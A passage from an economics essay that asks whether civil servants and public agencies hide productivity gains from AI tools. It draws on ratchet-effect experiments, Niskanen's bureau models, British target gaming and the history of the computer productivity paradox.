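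| Condition | People | Average mailers, first period | Made 29 or fewer | Made exactly 28 or 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no threat | 42 | 34.6 | 24% | 2% |
| Threat to each individual | 45 | 29.4 | 71% | 36% |
| Threat to the group, no talking | 42 | 33.5 | 29% | 10% |
| Threat to the group, after talking | 49 | 31.7 | 53% | 37% |

The last column is the clearest sign of deliberate restriction. More than a third of the workers under individual threat stopped at the limit or one short of it. If they had just been slow, their output would have been spread across all the lower numbers.

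The effect almost vanished when the threat applied to the group. Each person was then better off working at full speed while the others held back, so hardly anyone held back. Three minutes of conversation restored much of the restriction, even though the screens remained and the experimenters still counted each person's output in private, so nobody could catch a member who broke the agreement. The result for the groups that talked is less certain than the one for individuals. When Cardella and Depew compared session averages, to allow for group members influencing one another, the gap between these groups and the baseline fell just short of statistical significance, though the gap between session medians was significant.

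Holding back also made people slower later. In the second period, people in the individual condition averaged 39.8 mailers, against 44.6 in the baseline. Some of them were now earning only 10 cents, which might have discouraged them, so the researchers tested another 51 people who earned 20 cents in the first period and 10 cents in the second regardless of output. They averaged 43.6, so the lower rate made little difference. Cardella and Depew conclude that people who had restricted their output had practised less and found fewer shortcuts, which reduced their later output by at least 9 percent. Office staff who hide what an AI tool can do may similarly never learn to use it well.

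The ratchet was unusually easy to see in this experiment because participants knew the exact limit and penalty, and no manager had to decide whether to apply the penalty. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a ratchet they are sure of, but not how often real employers apply one. Nearly 30 percent of those under individual threat went over the limit anyway and took the cut.

Cardella and Depew suggest that firms should judge output by group where they can, especially where workers seldom talk to one another. Agencies often track the output of whole offices, but staff in the same office talk often, which makes them more like the groups that reached an agreement. However, the experiment's rule counted how many people went over the limit, and Cardella and Depew expect that workers would find it harder to coordinate if the employer looked only at total output, as a finance ministry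 does.

Judging workers as a group is also different from paying them as a group, and everyone in the experiment kept her own piece rate. Franke and Kaul describe another Hawthorne experiment in which the company based five women's bonuses on the output of those five alone, instead of the output of a much larger group. Output per worker rose by about 13 percent and fell back when the company restored the old scheme. An employer who pools pay to discourage collusion may therefore get less effort from each worker.

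### Competition and the evidence from real firms

Competition can also largely remove the effect. In the experiment by Charness and colleagues, workers chose high or low output, and a firm then chose how much to charge them for the right to work. Cardella and Depew report that a substantial number of able workers chose low output in the first period to avoid the higher charge in the second. The effect almost disappeared when the experimenters introduced competition among either workers or firms.

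Not every experiment has found a ratchet effect. Cardella and Depew describe a 1999 study by Cooper and colleagues in which both students and Chinese managers held back when they played the part of productive firms. But in a 1998 experiment by Ananish Chaudhuri, most workers showed how productive they were. The people playing the employer seldom raised the quota afterwards, so the workers had little to fear. Perhaps nobody in that experiment understood the game well enough to exploit it.

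Bojilov and colleagues call the evidence from real workplaces mixed. In one study they review, Bruce Shearer and Charles Bellemare told tree planters that their future piece rate would depend on their performance over a few days, and the planters cut their effort by around 20 percent. Douglas Allen and Dean Lueck found no sign of this effect in farm contracts, perhaps because competition in farming is strong. Johannes Abeler and colleagues showed that workers find it very hard to reason through incentives spread over time. A new employee may fail to hold back only because she hasn't yet worked out that it would benefit her.

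Bojilov and colleagues have better data than most, from the sales force of CCU, Chile's largest drinks company. Much of a salesperson's pay depended on monthly sales goals, which supervisors in part of the company set at their own discretion. The researchers first estimated how strongly each supervisor raised goals after good months. On average, a salesperson who sold an extra 10 percent of her goal could expect her next goal to be about 6 percent higher than it would otherwise have been (a λ of about 0.6 in Weitzman's notation).

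In August 2016 the company replaced the supervisors' judgement with a single published formula. Ratcheting fell for people who had worked under the harshest supervisors and rose for those who had worked under lenient ones. Sales rose by about 19 percent more for each standard deviation of ratcheting that a supervisor had applied before the change. The researchers estimate that ending ratcheting altogether would raise sales by 34 to 39 percent. They treat this as an upper bound because no firm could convincingly promise never to use past sales again.

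Going from no ratcheting to some did about twice as much harm as going from an average level to a high one. Weitzman's formula gives a similar pattern. With a discount rate of 10 percent per review, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 halves the effective reward for an extra unit, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the remaining reward by only about a seventh. An employer who switches from raising targets steeply to raising them moderately should therefore expect only part of the benefit of not raising them at all.

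The company made other changes when it centralised its sales force, and close to half of the salespeople got a new supervisor that month. The researchers checked for such effects in several ways, and their main result held. The evidence from before centralisation is weaker. Salespeople seem to have sold less under harsher supervisors, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Other evidence from CCU suggests more directly that salespeople held back. In a union document from 2017, salespeople called the goals a "brake on sales". After the change, a salesperson's daily sales were 8 percent lower once she had reached 80 percent of her monthly goal than earlier in the month, and 18 percent lower just after she passed the goal. Commission stopped growing at 125 percent of the goal, which would explain a slowdown near that point but not one that began at 80 percent.

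Managers may respond differently from the people under them. In nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, successful managers saw their raised targets as less difficult. The pattern was stronger where successful managers knew more than their superiors about future performance, and where long-term promises were more believable. Perhaps superiors in those companies let successful managers keep part of their gains. If so, people with private knowledge won't necessarily hide it, provided they expect fair treatment.

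### Misleading the boss about a new technology

A worker can produce at full speed and still hide a better way of doing the job. An experiment in Sialkot, a city in Pakistan that makes about 30 million soccer balls a year, comes close to showing this. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017, *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*) designed a new metal die that wasted less artificial leather when cutting the panels of a ball. It cut total costs by about 1 percent, a worthwhile saving in an industry with profit margins of about 8 percent.

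J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly divided 132 firms into three groups. One group received the die, a blueprint and a half-hour demonstration, another received the die's value in cash, and the third received nothing. The researchers counted a firm as an adopter once it had made 1,000 balls with the die. After 15 months, at most six firms had done so.

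The problem seems to have been how the firms paid their workers. Most cutters earned a piece rate, and the new die slowed them down at first, so they stood to lose money while they learned to use it. They also gained nothing from saving their employer's material. Some told the owners that the die did not work.

The researchers then ran a second experiment with the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. At about half of these firms, the researchers offered one cutter and one printer a bonus of roughly a month's wages, $120 to $150, for showing the owner that they could use the die well. Each group included 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 firms with the bonus offer had adopted the die, and none of the 13 without the offer had.

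The numbers are small, although the difference is statistically significant. The bonus may not explain all of it, because the researchers also told owners in the bonus group why their employees might be resisting the die. The other owners got only a reminder and the offer of another demonstration. Owners who learned that their cutters had a reason to mislead them might have stopped believing the cutters even without a bonus.

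The cutters expected to lose money under the existing piece rate, so they were not responding to a ratchet. The experiment supports the more general point that workers may misinform an employer about a technology when the truth would cost them money. NBER's *Organizational Barriers to Adoption of New Technology* (2015) quotes the researchers' conclusion that employees probably need to expect a share of the gains. It also reports that some owners were reluctant to disturb their pay arrangements with workers.

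The die saved the owner's material but slowed the cutters down, so they didn't want to use it. But an AI tool in an office usually saves the worker's own time, so a caseworker who wants to protect herself can use it without telling anyone, and has no need to reject or criticize it.

### Do workers hide AI?

Many civil servants use AI tools that their employer did not give them. The British think tank Re:State surveyed 1,265 civil servants in 2025. *Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill 2026) reports that 30 percent used AI, and that 59 percent of those users, or about 18 percent of all respondents, at least sometimes used tools their department had not supplied. Re:State's *Launching the Alternative People Survey 2026* reports that 78 percent thought AI helped them do their job better. The survey is anonymous, which should encourage honesty, but the respondents may not be typical if Re:State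 recruited them through an open link, as it did for the 2026 round.

Other evidence supports this. In Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, interviewee David Black says that many civil servants use ChatGPT on their personal phones. Hill notes that the first chief AI officer at HMRC, the British tax authority, admitted that he could not track what his department was using.

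None of this shows that staff are hiding productivity gains. A manager may know that her team uses ChatGPT. Staff may also use their own tools for ordinary reasons, such as working in a department that has been slow to introduce AI. In Civil Service World's *Civil servants should be more involved in shaping AI adoption, report says*, the head of the FDA, a civil service union, complains that some departments have rolled out AI much further than others. Staff who keep an outside tool secret may be worried about the rules. A minister's answer from June 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Culture, Media and Sport* (2026), explains that departments supply tools that meet security standards and are approved for official use. An official who pastes a case file into a public chatbot could get into trouble even if it saved her no time.

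Hiding the tool and hiding the time it saves can have opposite effects on the productivity figures:

| | Manager knows about the time saved | Manager does not know about the time saved |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager knows about the tool** | The office can decide what to do with the gain | A caseworker uses the official tool, finishes early and keeps quiet |
| **Manager does not know about the tool** | The caseworker closes more cases and takes the credit | The caseworker uses her own phone and keeps the spare time |

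Workers may hide their use of AI because they fear that colleagues will think them lazy or less able. That fear gives them a reason to conceal how they did the work, but not how much they did. Their extra output would still appear in the office's figures, although their manager would not know where it came from. A social penalty for admitting to AI use could therefore be widespread without explaining any missing productivity.

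Even when a department gives everyone an official AI assistant, each user knows better than her manager how much time it saves her. Hill warns that individuals may keep the benefit by working a little less hard on the same workload, so the benefit never reaches the organisation. This is an absorbed gain unless they deliberately conceal how long the work now takes.

Some consultants do hide from fixed-price clients how much time AI saves them. They have the motive that the theory requires, since a client who knew the true hours could ask for a lower price next time. The available surveys of civil servants measure who uses AI, which tools they use and how much time they think it saves, but not how many of them hide the saving from their managers.

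*People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) reports that about a quarter of respondents to the British civil service's own annual staff survey said AI saves them at least an hour a week. The government publishes the results, so these respondents were in effect telling their employer about the gain, which counts against a general culture of silence.

But officials can safely admit it in a survey. Each answer is one of very many, and no manager will raise an official's personal target because of it. Officials are in much the same position as the people in the envelope experiment who faced a group threat and could not talk beforehand, most of whom did not hold back. Roy's colleagues were also open with people who could not use the information against them, but slowed down when the time-study men arrived. A better test would compare what the same civil servants say in an anonymous survey with what they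 tell the manager who assigns their work.

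## How do budgets and targets in public agencies change the incentive?

Most officials earn a fixed salary, so they have no piece rate that could be cut when their output rises, and the factory evidence is hard to apply to them. In Weitzman's formula, if the bonus is zero, the effective reward for an extra unit is also zero, however quickly the target adjusts to output. A caseworker may therefore keep the time she saves simply because she would earn nothing for doing more work, and a promise not to raise her target would not change that.

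An official who saves time with AI has a reason to hide the saving only if she would lose something by revealing it. She could lose slack, such as an unhurried day or the time to read a difficult file twice, because her manager may give her a larger caseload. Her agency also has slack, in money and posts, and the treasury may cut the agency's budget or staff if it finds out.

### The official and her manager

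For each caseworker in the office of 100, 26 minutes a day comes to about 95 hours over a working year of 220 days. Suppose she values each of those hours at £5, much less than her wage, because she still has to spend them at her desk. Keeping quiet is then worth about £480 a year to her. If a promotion would be worth £4,000 a year, speaking up would have to raise her chance of getting it by 12 percentage points to make up for the lost time. If her manager would take only half of the time, 6 points would be enough.

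These figures are invented, but they show that a small penalty can prevent disclosure when the reward for disclosing is also small. An ambitious junior official might still prefer to show off the tool, but a colleague at the top of her grade has little reason to.

Managers often have little to offer in return. *Contracts Offered by Bureaucrats* (Khalil, Kim and Lawarrée, 2013) models a bureaucrat who has a fixed budget and sets the terms for her own staff. If her aims also differ from her funder's, she offers staff only weak incentives. When a manager on a fixed budget pays a caseworker a bonus, she has less money for other things she wants to buy.

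### The agency and its treasury

Niskanen had two theories of how a bureau uses its budget, and they lead to different predictions about AI. In his 1971 book, he assumed that the head of a bureau wants the largest budget he can get. The sponsor, usually a legislature or finance ministry, will pay up to the full value it places on the bureau's output. Weimer (2013) explains in *The synergy of practice and theory* that the bureau then expands until its costs use up the budget or the sponsor places no value on any more output.

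Suppose the sponsor values the first case each day at £100 and each further case at 10p less. Its total value for Q cases is then about £100Q − £0.05Q². The bureau chooses Q, and AI lowers the cost of a case:

| Cost per case | Cases a day | Daily budget | Budget left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60 | 800 | £48,000 | £0 |
| £56.50 | 870 | £49,155 | £0 |
| £50 | 1,000 | £50,000 | £0 |
| £45 | 1,000 | £50,000 | £5,000 |

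A 6 percent fall in costs raises output by about 9 percent, and the budget grows as well. A forecaster would see the gain at once. The bureau does produce the extra cases, but they are a poor use of money, because the 800th costs £60 and is worth only about £20 to the sponsor. Further savings turn into what Niskanen called "fat" only when the cost falls below £50.

Niskanen was dissatisfied with this result, because bureaus in the most common case produced too much but wasted nothing. In 1975 he revised the model so that bureaucrats also value the discretionary budget, which is the difference between the budget and the lowest cost of producing the output. Bureaucrats are not allowed to take that difference as income, so they take it in other forms, including easier management. They also have a reason to hide it, because a sponsor who learned the true cost might give them less next time.

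This second theory is the ratchet effect at the level of the agency. It also shows how a gain can go unreported even when colleagues don't hide it from each other. If the head of an office uses his slack to make managing easier, he has no need to press his caseworkers for the 26 minutes they save. They can tell him about the saving, and he can leave it out of his budget request.

Weimer calls the empirical record of Niskanen's model mixed. The theory is hard to test, because its predictions depend on how closely the sponsor supervises the bureau and on what officials want. The sponsor may not want the truth either. Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026), in *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, model an agency director and a political overseer. The director values the size of his agency, measured as

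staff + θ × AI systems

where θ is how much an AI system counts when he argues for money. If θ is zero, replacing clerks with software makes his agency look smaller, and he has a reason to avoid it. If θ is large, he may buy software partly because it impresses the people who fund him. The overseer wants better service and lower costs, but pays a political price for any visible change in staff numbers, up or down. A minister who dreads announcing job cuts may prefer not to learn that six posts are spare.

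### Work that is hard to observe

A superior can raise a target only for something she can count. The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified government work by whether outsiders can observe its outputs (what staff do) and its outcomes (what difference it makes). *Social sector productivity* (Tavich, 2017) applied his categories to New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development. The last column of the table below adds what each category implies for a productivity gain from AI.

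| Type of work | Example from the ministry | Can a superior observe outputs? | And outcomes? | If AI speeds up the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Paying income support to older people | Yes | Yes | She can count the extra cases and raise the target |
| Procedural | Policy advice | Yes | No | She can count papers but not tell whether they are better |
| Craft | Helping people into work | No | Yes | She sees more people in jobs but not how staff achieved it |
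| Coping | Child protection | No | No | She may notice nothing |

Staff have the most reason to hide productivity gains in production work. A social worker who writes her case notes faster has little need to hide it from a superior who has no measure of her work, so her gain is more likely to be absorbed or go unmeasured. A benefits caseworker has more reason to hide a gain because her output can be counted, but she is also easier to catch because a manager can time her cases. Hiding gains is therefore most useful where superiors can count output but don't know how much staff could produce.

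Wilson's categories are rough, and he advised using them with caution. Tavich notes that paying benefits includes preventing fraud, which takes more discretion and is harder to observe. Resh and Cho (2019), in *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy*, note that nobody had systematically measured the scheme's dimensions at any level of government. They coded more than 20,000 objectives of US federal agencies by whether an agency's own work could account for success. Political appointments were associated with worse performance in production and craft agencies. This suggests that the distinction matters in practice, but not that staff in those agencies hide more.

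Public agencies also do several jobs for several masters. *Incentives and Organizations in the Public Sector* (2002), the economist Avinash Dixit's review of incentive theory and case studies, discusses this difficulty. A benefits office may answer to a treasury that wants lower costs, auditors who want fewer errors and legislators who want shorter waits. If the treasury rewards closed cases, the auditors may respond by punishing mistakes more severely, so the office gets little overall reward for speeding up. If the office then uses its AI gain to improve accuracy, the auditors get fewer errors, but the treasury sees no saving and may suspect the office of hiding one.

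### Officials who care about the work

All of this assumes that officials want an easier life. Research on public service motivation, which Pieroni and Rossello Roig review, finds that many of them care about the public interest as well as their pay. Niskanen later accepted that some bureaucrats are zealots for what their bureau produces, and said that as an official he had been a zealot for efficiency. A caseworker who cares about claimants might spend her 26 minutes on the people in the queue and be happy to say so if asked.

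But staff who care about their work may also hide a productivity gain. If a caseworker thinks claimants need longer interviews but her manager wants more closed cases, she can protect the interviews by not revealing how quickly she now does the paperwork. The public may be better off, but the official figures don't distinguish her office from one where staff spend the saved time on longer breaks.

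Staff motivation may also change with the terms of the job. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) distinguish "saints", who report their own failings, and "honest triers", who don't manipulate the figures, from "reactive gamers", who share the organisation's goals but play the system when they have a reason and an opportunity. They argue that honest staff who see gamers prosper learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. An agency could therefore start with few people who hide gains and have more after its first harsh target.

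### Schools with different horizons

The most direct evidence of a ratchet in a public service comes from schools. Under a system set up in 1996, North Carolina paid a bonus to the principal and all the teachers of any school whose test scores beat a target. The state based the target on the same pupils' earlier scores, so a school that taught its fourth-graders unusually well faced a harder target when those pupils reached fifth grade.

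Macartney (2016), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, compared schools that end at fifth grade with schools that keep their pupils until eighth. A high fifth-grade score makes later targets harder, but a school that ends at fifth grade leaves those targets to the next school. If schools were holding back to avoid harder targets, fifth-grade scores should have risen more in the schools that end there once the bonus began. They rose by 4.7 to 5.9 percent of a standard deviation more, after Macartney subtracted the equivalent difference for lower grades to allow for other trends. By comparison, earlier research attributes 8 to 15 percent of a standard deviation in scores to teachers. More than half of the effect Macartney found seems to reflect effort, and much of the rest probably comes from principals moving their better teachers between grades.

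The result is good evidence that public employees respond to a ratchet. However, the staff studied could earn a bonus under a published formula, and most officials have neither the chance of a bonus nor a published formula. The result is also not evidence that anyone concealed a better method.

Macartney also refines the simple theory by accounting for how pupils build on what they have learned. An extra point this year raises next year's target by α points, but it also raises next year's score by γ points, so only the difference, α − γ, discourages the school. A caseworker has some of the same protection if using AI heavily this year makes her better at it next year. If the tool only helps her clear her current cases, γ is zero and she faces the full increase in the target.

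### Hospitals that exaggerated

Emergency waits in English hospitals fell when managers had more to lose from missing targets than from beating them. In the early 2000s, the government gave about 600 health service organisations star ratings based on some 50 kinds of target. It published the results, and managers of organisations that did badly risked losing their jobs. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004. By March 2003, hardly anyone on an English waiting list had waited more than 12 months for a planned admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no such regime, the shares were 10, 16 and 22 percent.

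Some of the improvement was false. Bevan and Hood report that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. A major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. In 2004/05, official figures put 96 percent of emergency patients within the four-hour limit, but only 77 percent of patients in an independent survey said they were within it.

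The survey figure had been 69 percent two years earlier, so part of the gain was probably real. Nicholas Timmins, whom the LSE quotes in its account of Bevan's research, has no doubt that the regime cut waiting times. Bevan and Hood are more cautious, because nobody systematically audited the figures.

These managers did the opposite of hiding gains, but a target can encourage both. An ambulance trust below the 75 percent standard for urgent calls had strong reason to report improvements, even false ones. A trust above the standard had little to gain from doing better, and trusts did aim to meet 75 percent without exceeding it. There is also some evidence of ratchet effects. Bevan and Hood cite research by Goddard and colleagues that found clear ones in health care cost targets in the 1990s. *Gaming in targetworld* (Hood, 2006), which drew on interviews with senior officials, found signs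 of all the classic forms of target gaming across British government.

### Money at the end of the year

An agency funded by a treasury can get rid of slack in its budget by spending it. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that US federal agencies spend 4.9 times as much on procurement in the last week of the financial year as in an average week in the rest of the year. The IT projects they buy at the end of the year also have substantially lower quality ratings.

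Niskanen's second theory predicts something like this, since an agency that returns money shows that it can manage with less. But because the money expires, the agency has reason to spend it even if Congress never cuts a later budget. A prudent manager might also hold a reserve for emergencies until the final weeks. The study shows convincingly that agencies spend leftover money badly, but not that they do so to conceal their true costs. If AI saved an agency money in March, the agency could spend much of it by the end of September without anyone lying about costs.

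### Staffing in US federal agencies

Staffing records might show whether AI gains are making agencies smaller. Pieroni and Rossello Roig examined US federal employment from 2019 to 2024. They gave each occupation a fixed score for how far AI could in principle affect its tasks, then averaged the scores across each agency's staff. A one-standard-deviation rise in an agency's score in a quarter went with a 1.4-percentage-point fall in its share of routine jobs and a 1.5-point rise in its share of expert jobs.

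The score does not measure whether anyone used AI. Each occupation's score is fixed, so an agency's average can change only when its mix of jobs does. An agency that replaced clerks with analysts for reasons unrelated to AI would show the same pattern. Pieroni and Rossello Roig say that the method cannot identify the effects of deploying AI. The result for experts turns negative when they define experts as the best-paid quarter of staff.

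The pattern is compatible with an agency keeping its budget and raising the grade of its posts. An agency might well use up a saving this way when cutting staff is politically difficult, and the saving would then not show up in its spending. Testing this would require records of which tools each agency used and what it produced afterwards.

### When agencies gain by claiming savings

British departments currently have a reason to publicize savings, because an official who hides every saving makes her department more likely to miss its target. In 2024 the government set a 2 percent target for efficiency, savings and productivity. HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026) reports that departments delivered £16bn, or 4.1 percent of the relevant day-to-day budgets.

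Of the £16bn, about £9.2bn is efficiency, which means getting the same or more output for less money, or more output for the same money. The other £7.2bn is other savings, including lower demand, policy changes and planned spending that never went ahead. The housing and local government department reported £595m in total, of which only £7m was efficiency. Health accounts for nearly two-thirds of the £16bn. On the published shares, efficiency in this sense comes to about 2.3 percent of budgets across government, and about 1.4 percent outside health.

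Departments measure efficiency against what they would have spent without the improvement, not against what they spent last year. Suppose the caseworker office expected applications to rise to 850 a day and planned to hire six more people. With AI, it handles all 850 with its existing 100 staff. It can properly report an efficiency saving of six salaries, less the cost of the software, even though its spending has not fallen. But if it had exaggerated how many staff it would need, it could report a saving without having improved anything. Departments supply the figures themselves. HM Treasury checks them with departmental finance teams, but the National Audit Office has not audited them.

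All 17 departments reported at least 2 percent, and five reported between 2.1 and 2.4 percent. This resembles the crowding around a target that Bevan and Hood describe, but it is weak evidence of gaming, because departments that planned to meet the target and succeeded would report similar figures.

Departments attributed £366m of savings to technology and digital transformation, which is 4 percent of the reported efficiencies and less than a tenth of 1 percent of the budgets concerned. This is awkward for the thesis about hidden AI gains, because departments that knew of large AI savings had a good opportunity to claim them. The actual savings from technology could be higher, since digital redesign of services can fall under another heading, and about a quarter of all efficiencies are in an "other" category that comes mostly from the health service. A department that had already met its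 target might also have kept some savings back for the next year. Even so, the statistics give little support to the idea that departments are withholding large savings, though they don't rule out savings that caseworkers hide from their departments.

A department's incentive to disclose productivity gains depends on how disclosure affects its budget. Courty, Heinrich and Marschke note in *Setting the Standards* that performing above or below a public-sector standard can lead to budget rewards or revisions. A department that expects a reward will claim as large a gain as it can. If it expects the treasury to cut its budget, it will claim only enough to meet the standard.

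### Would different terms bring gains into the open?

The obvious remedy is to let agencies keep what they save. Suppose the caseworker office could save £240,000 a year, and that it values hidden savings at half as much as money it can spend openly, because it can use them only as slack. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the treasury would have to let the office keep the whole saving for eight years to make disclosure worthwhile. If the office valued hidden savings at only a quarter as much as money it can spend openly, just over three years would be enough. Letting agencies keep savings for one year is therefore unlikely to persuade them to disclose much.

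A promise to let agencies keep their savings has to be believable. Liebman and Mahoney analyse the gains from letting agencies carry unspent money into the next year. According to Chicago Booth's summary of their research, Congress should also commit to preserving the amount carried over in future budgets, because agencies would otherwise be likely to reject the offer. Soviet planners had the same commitment problem. Allowing carryover would also cost Congress some control over spending, and agencies might put off decisions.

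Sharing gains with staff addresses the incentives between an official and her manager, and public employees do sometimes respond to rewards. In *Hierarchy and Performance Pay*, Genicot, Mansoor and Mansuri (2026) ran a randomised trial in an agricultural advice service across 131 sub-districts of Punjab, Pakistan. Some staff earned bonuses based on digital records of their activity, while others earned bonuses based on their supervisor's judgement, with or without light oversight of the supervisor. All three schemes increased contact with farmers, and oversight reduced favouritism. *Can Bureaucrats Really Be Paid Like CEOs?* reports a trial with school administrators in rural China, in which large rewards for reducing anaemia among pupils worked and small ones did not. Unrestricted grants also reduced anaemia. But a World Bank blog post describes team bonuses in Britain's job-placement agency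 as relatively unsuccessful.

None of these trials shows that staff had been hiding gains, because a bonus can also make people work harder. The payment to soccer-ball cutters in Sialkot is a better model, since it rewarded them for demonstrating the technology. An office could offer a similar reward in time instead of money. A caseworker who showed her manager how to save 26 minutes might permanently keep ten of them. She would have an incentive to speak up even without a piece rate, provided she trusted her manager not to take those ten minutes back later.

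Comparing similar offices weakens the ratchet by making each office's target depend mostly on what the others do. If 20 offices share a target that follows their average output, an extra unit from one office raises the target by only a twentieth as much. The target still catches up with the average at the same speed, so the future bonus lost by producing that unit also falls to a twentieth. With λ at 0.5 and r at 0.1, the loss drops from 83 percent of the bonus to about 4 percent, which raises the effective reward from 17 percent to 96 percent. But the offices have to be alike, which is more plausible for benefit payments than for child protection, and they have to be unable to agree on a comfortable pace. If staff in all 20 hide the same AI gain, comparing them will not expose it. Bevan and Hood add that uniform targets reduce ratchets but increase crowding around the standard, and an office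 already well above it may let its performance slip.

The bluntest remedy is to cut staff and see whether output falls. Suppose the treasury removes six of the 100 caseworkers. If there was no gain, the remaining 94 will close about 752 cases a day. If they had been hiding the gain or taking longer breaks, they can still close 800. If they had been using it to make sounder decisions, they can also close 800 by deciding more hastily, but the resulting appeals will arrive months later. A cut can therefore help show whether the gain was real, but a steady number of closed cases does not prove that anyone had concealed it.

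The large US federal staff reductions of 2025 may offer a natural test, but the employment data that Pieroni and Rossello Roig used end in late 2024, and staff numbers alone would not be enough. A useful comparison would follow caseloads, errors and waiting times in agencies that had similar tools but lost different shares of their staff. It would also have to account for who left. If departures were voluntary, people with the best prospects elsewhere may have gone first, and they may have been the best users of AI. Cuts also affect what the remaining staff disclose. If a treasury makes its cuts where people have admitted to saving time, officials in every other office have good reason not to report their own time savings.

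## What happened when public agencies got computers?

Computers are the closest precedent for AI in office work, and for about two decades economists struggled to find their benefits in the productivity figures. Economists call this the IT productivity paradox. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". In the preceding sentence, which Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues quote in *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, he noted that productivity growth had slowed, even in Japan, while everyone felt they were living through a technological revolution.

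David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that American total factor productivity growth fell from about 1.4 percent a year between 1929 and 1966 to only 0.04 percent a year between 1966 and 1989.

### Four explanations

Brynjolfsson (1993), in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*, reviewed the research and began by questioning whether gains from computers should have been visible in national statistics. Computers and related equipment were worth about 10 percent of a year's national output. If they earned a return of 20 percent, they would have raised output by 2 percent, spread over the 30 years it took to accumulate them. That is less than a tenth of a percentage point of growth a year, too little to detect among everything else that affects the economy.

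But researchers who looked at particular industries had also found disappointing returns, and Brynjolfsson grouped the possible reasons under four headings:

- **Mismeasurement.** Statisticians may have missed the extra output. Cash machines let people withdraw money at midnight, but they can lower a bank's measured productivity because customers write fewer cheques.
- **Lags.** People and organisations need time to learn. One study found that the strongest effects on how firms were organised came two to three years after the investment.
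- **Redistribution.** One firm's gain may be another's loss. In government, a tax office and the accountants on the other side might both buy better software and end up settling on the same tax bill.
- **Mismanagement.** Managers may have bought systems that did not help, or used them to create slack instead of output. The economist Stephen Roach thought manufacturers had used computers better than service firms because foreign competition left them less room for slack. By that reasoning, a public agency with no competitors should do worst of all.

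The list does not include deliberate concealment. Slack comes closest, but people can have slack without hiding it. Brynjolfsson suspected that measurement problems accounted for most of the gap.

### Better data and a boom

Economists made progress once they could follow individual firms. Lichtenberg estimated in *The Output Contributions of Computer Equipment and Personnel* that computers and computer staff contributed about 21 percent of firms' output but received only about 10 percent of the income that went to capital and labour.

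In *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000) compared the growth of computer capital with the growth of output in about 600 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over a single year, computers added roughly enough output to cover their cost. Over seven years, the implied returns were two to five times larger. They think this is because firms spent those years reorganising their work around the computers. The estimates for research spending did not rise in this way, so the pattern was not common to all investment in innovation. But the firms chose when to buy computers, and those with ambitious managers might have bought more computers and also improved for other reasons.

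National productivity growth then also rose, to roughly double its average over the previous 25 years in the second half of the 1990s. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, who had argued in 1994 that computers were too small a share of capital to matter much, now credited the production and use of computers with about two-thirds of the acceleration.

Economists still disagreed about who had gained. Robert Gordon argued that productivity had soared among firms that made computers, but that there was little evidence of extra growth among firms that used them. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, compared sectors that used computers heavily with those that did not. In manufacturing, labour productivity grew by 5.7 percent a year from 1990 to 1996 in the heavy users, against 2.6 percent in the other sectors. Outside manufacturing, the rates were nearly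 the same, at 0.9 percent for heavy users and 0.8 percent for the rest.

Computers may have done little for services, or statisticians may have been unable to measure their effects. American statisticians estimated growth in banks' output from growth in their employment, so measured labour productivity could not change however many computers the banks bought. *Do Computers Make Output Harder to Measure?* (McGuckin and Stiroh, 2000) explored whether computers were making the measurement problem worse. Most public agencies provide services, so the boom left it largely unclear whether computers had made them more productive.

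### Electric motors and old factories

In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David compared computers with the electric dynamo to explain why their productivity gains might take time. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. An owner who replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts saved little besides some fuel.

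The major gains from electricity came when firms gave machines their own motors and built new factories around the order of the work, which took a long time. Around 1900, about two decades after the lightbulb was invented, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories, according to David's figures in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. They reached about half around 1920.

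Economists call the new buildings, skills and routines complementary investments, because they make the technology much more valuable. An AI tool that drafts a letter in seconds saves the public little time if the letter then waits three days for a supervisor's signature. David thought these investments usually take decades. He also warned that organisations can spend heavily on arrangements that turn out not to work.

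Public agencies may take even longer than manufacturers did. A manufacturer could build an electric factory on an empty site and close the old one, but governments rarely set up a second benefits agency and close the first. A long delay in government would therefore not be evidence that anyone was hiding a gain.

### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later worked out how complementary investment in training and redesign distorts productivity statistics, because accountants record it as a cost.

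Suppose the office of 100 caseworkers takes ten of them off cases for two years to redesign forms, clean up records and train their colleagues. In the third year the ten return to casework, and the office closes 850 cases a day instead of 800.

| Period | Cases closed a day | Recorded cases per caseworker | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 800 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 720 | 7.2 | 8.0 |
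| Year 3 onwards | 850 | 8.5 | 8.2 |

The recorded figure falls by 10 percent and then rises above its starting point, which gives the curve its J shape. Both the fall and the rise are misleading. In the first two years the office was also producing a better way of working. If that improvement is worth as much as the 80 cases a day that the ten caseworkers would otherwise have closed, productivity did not fall.

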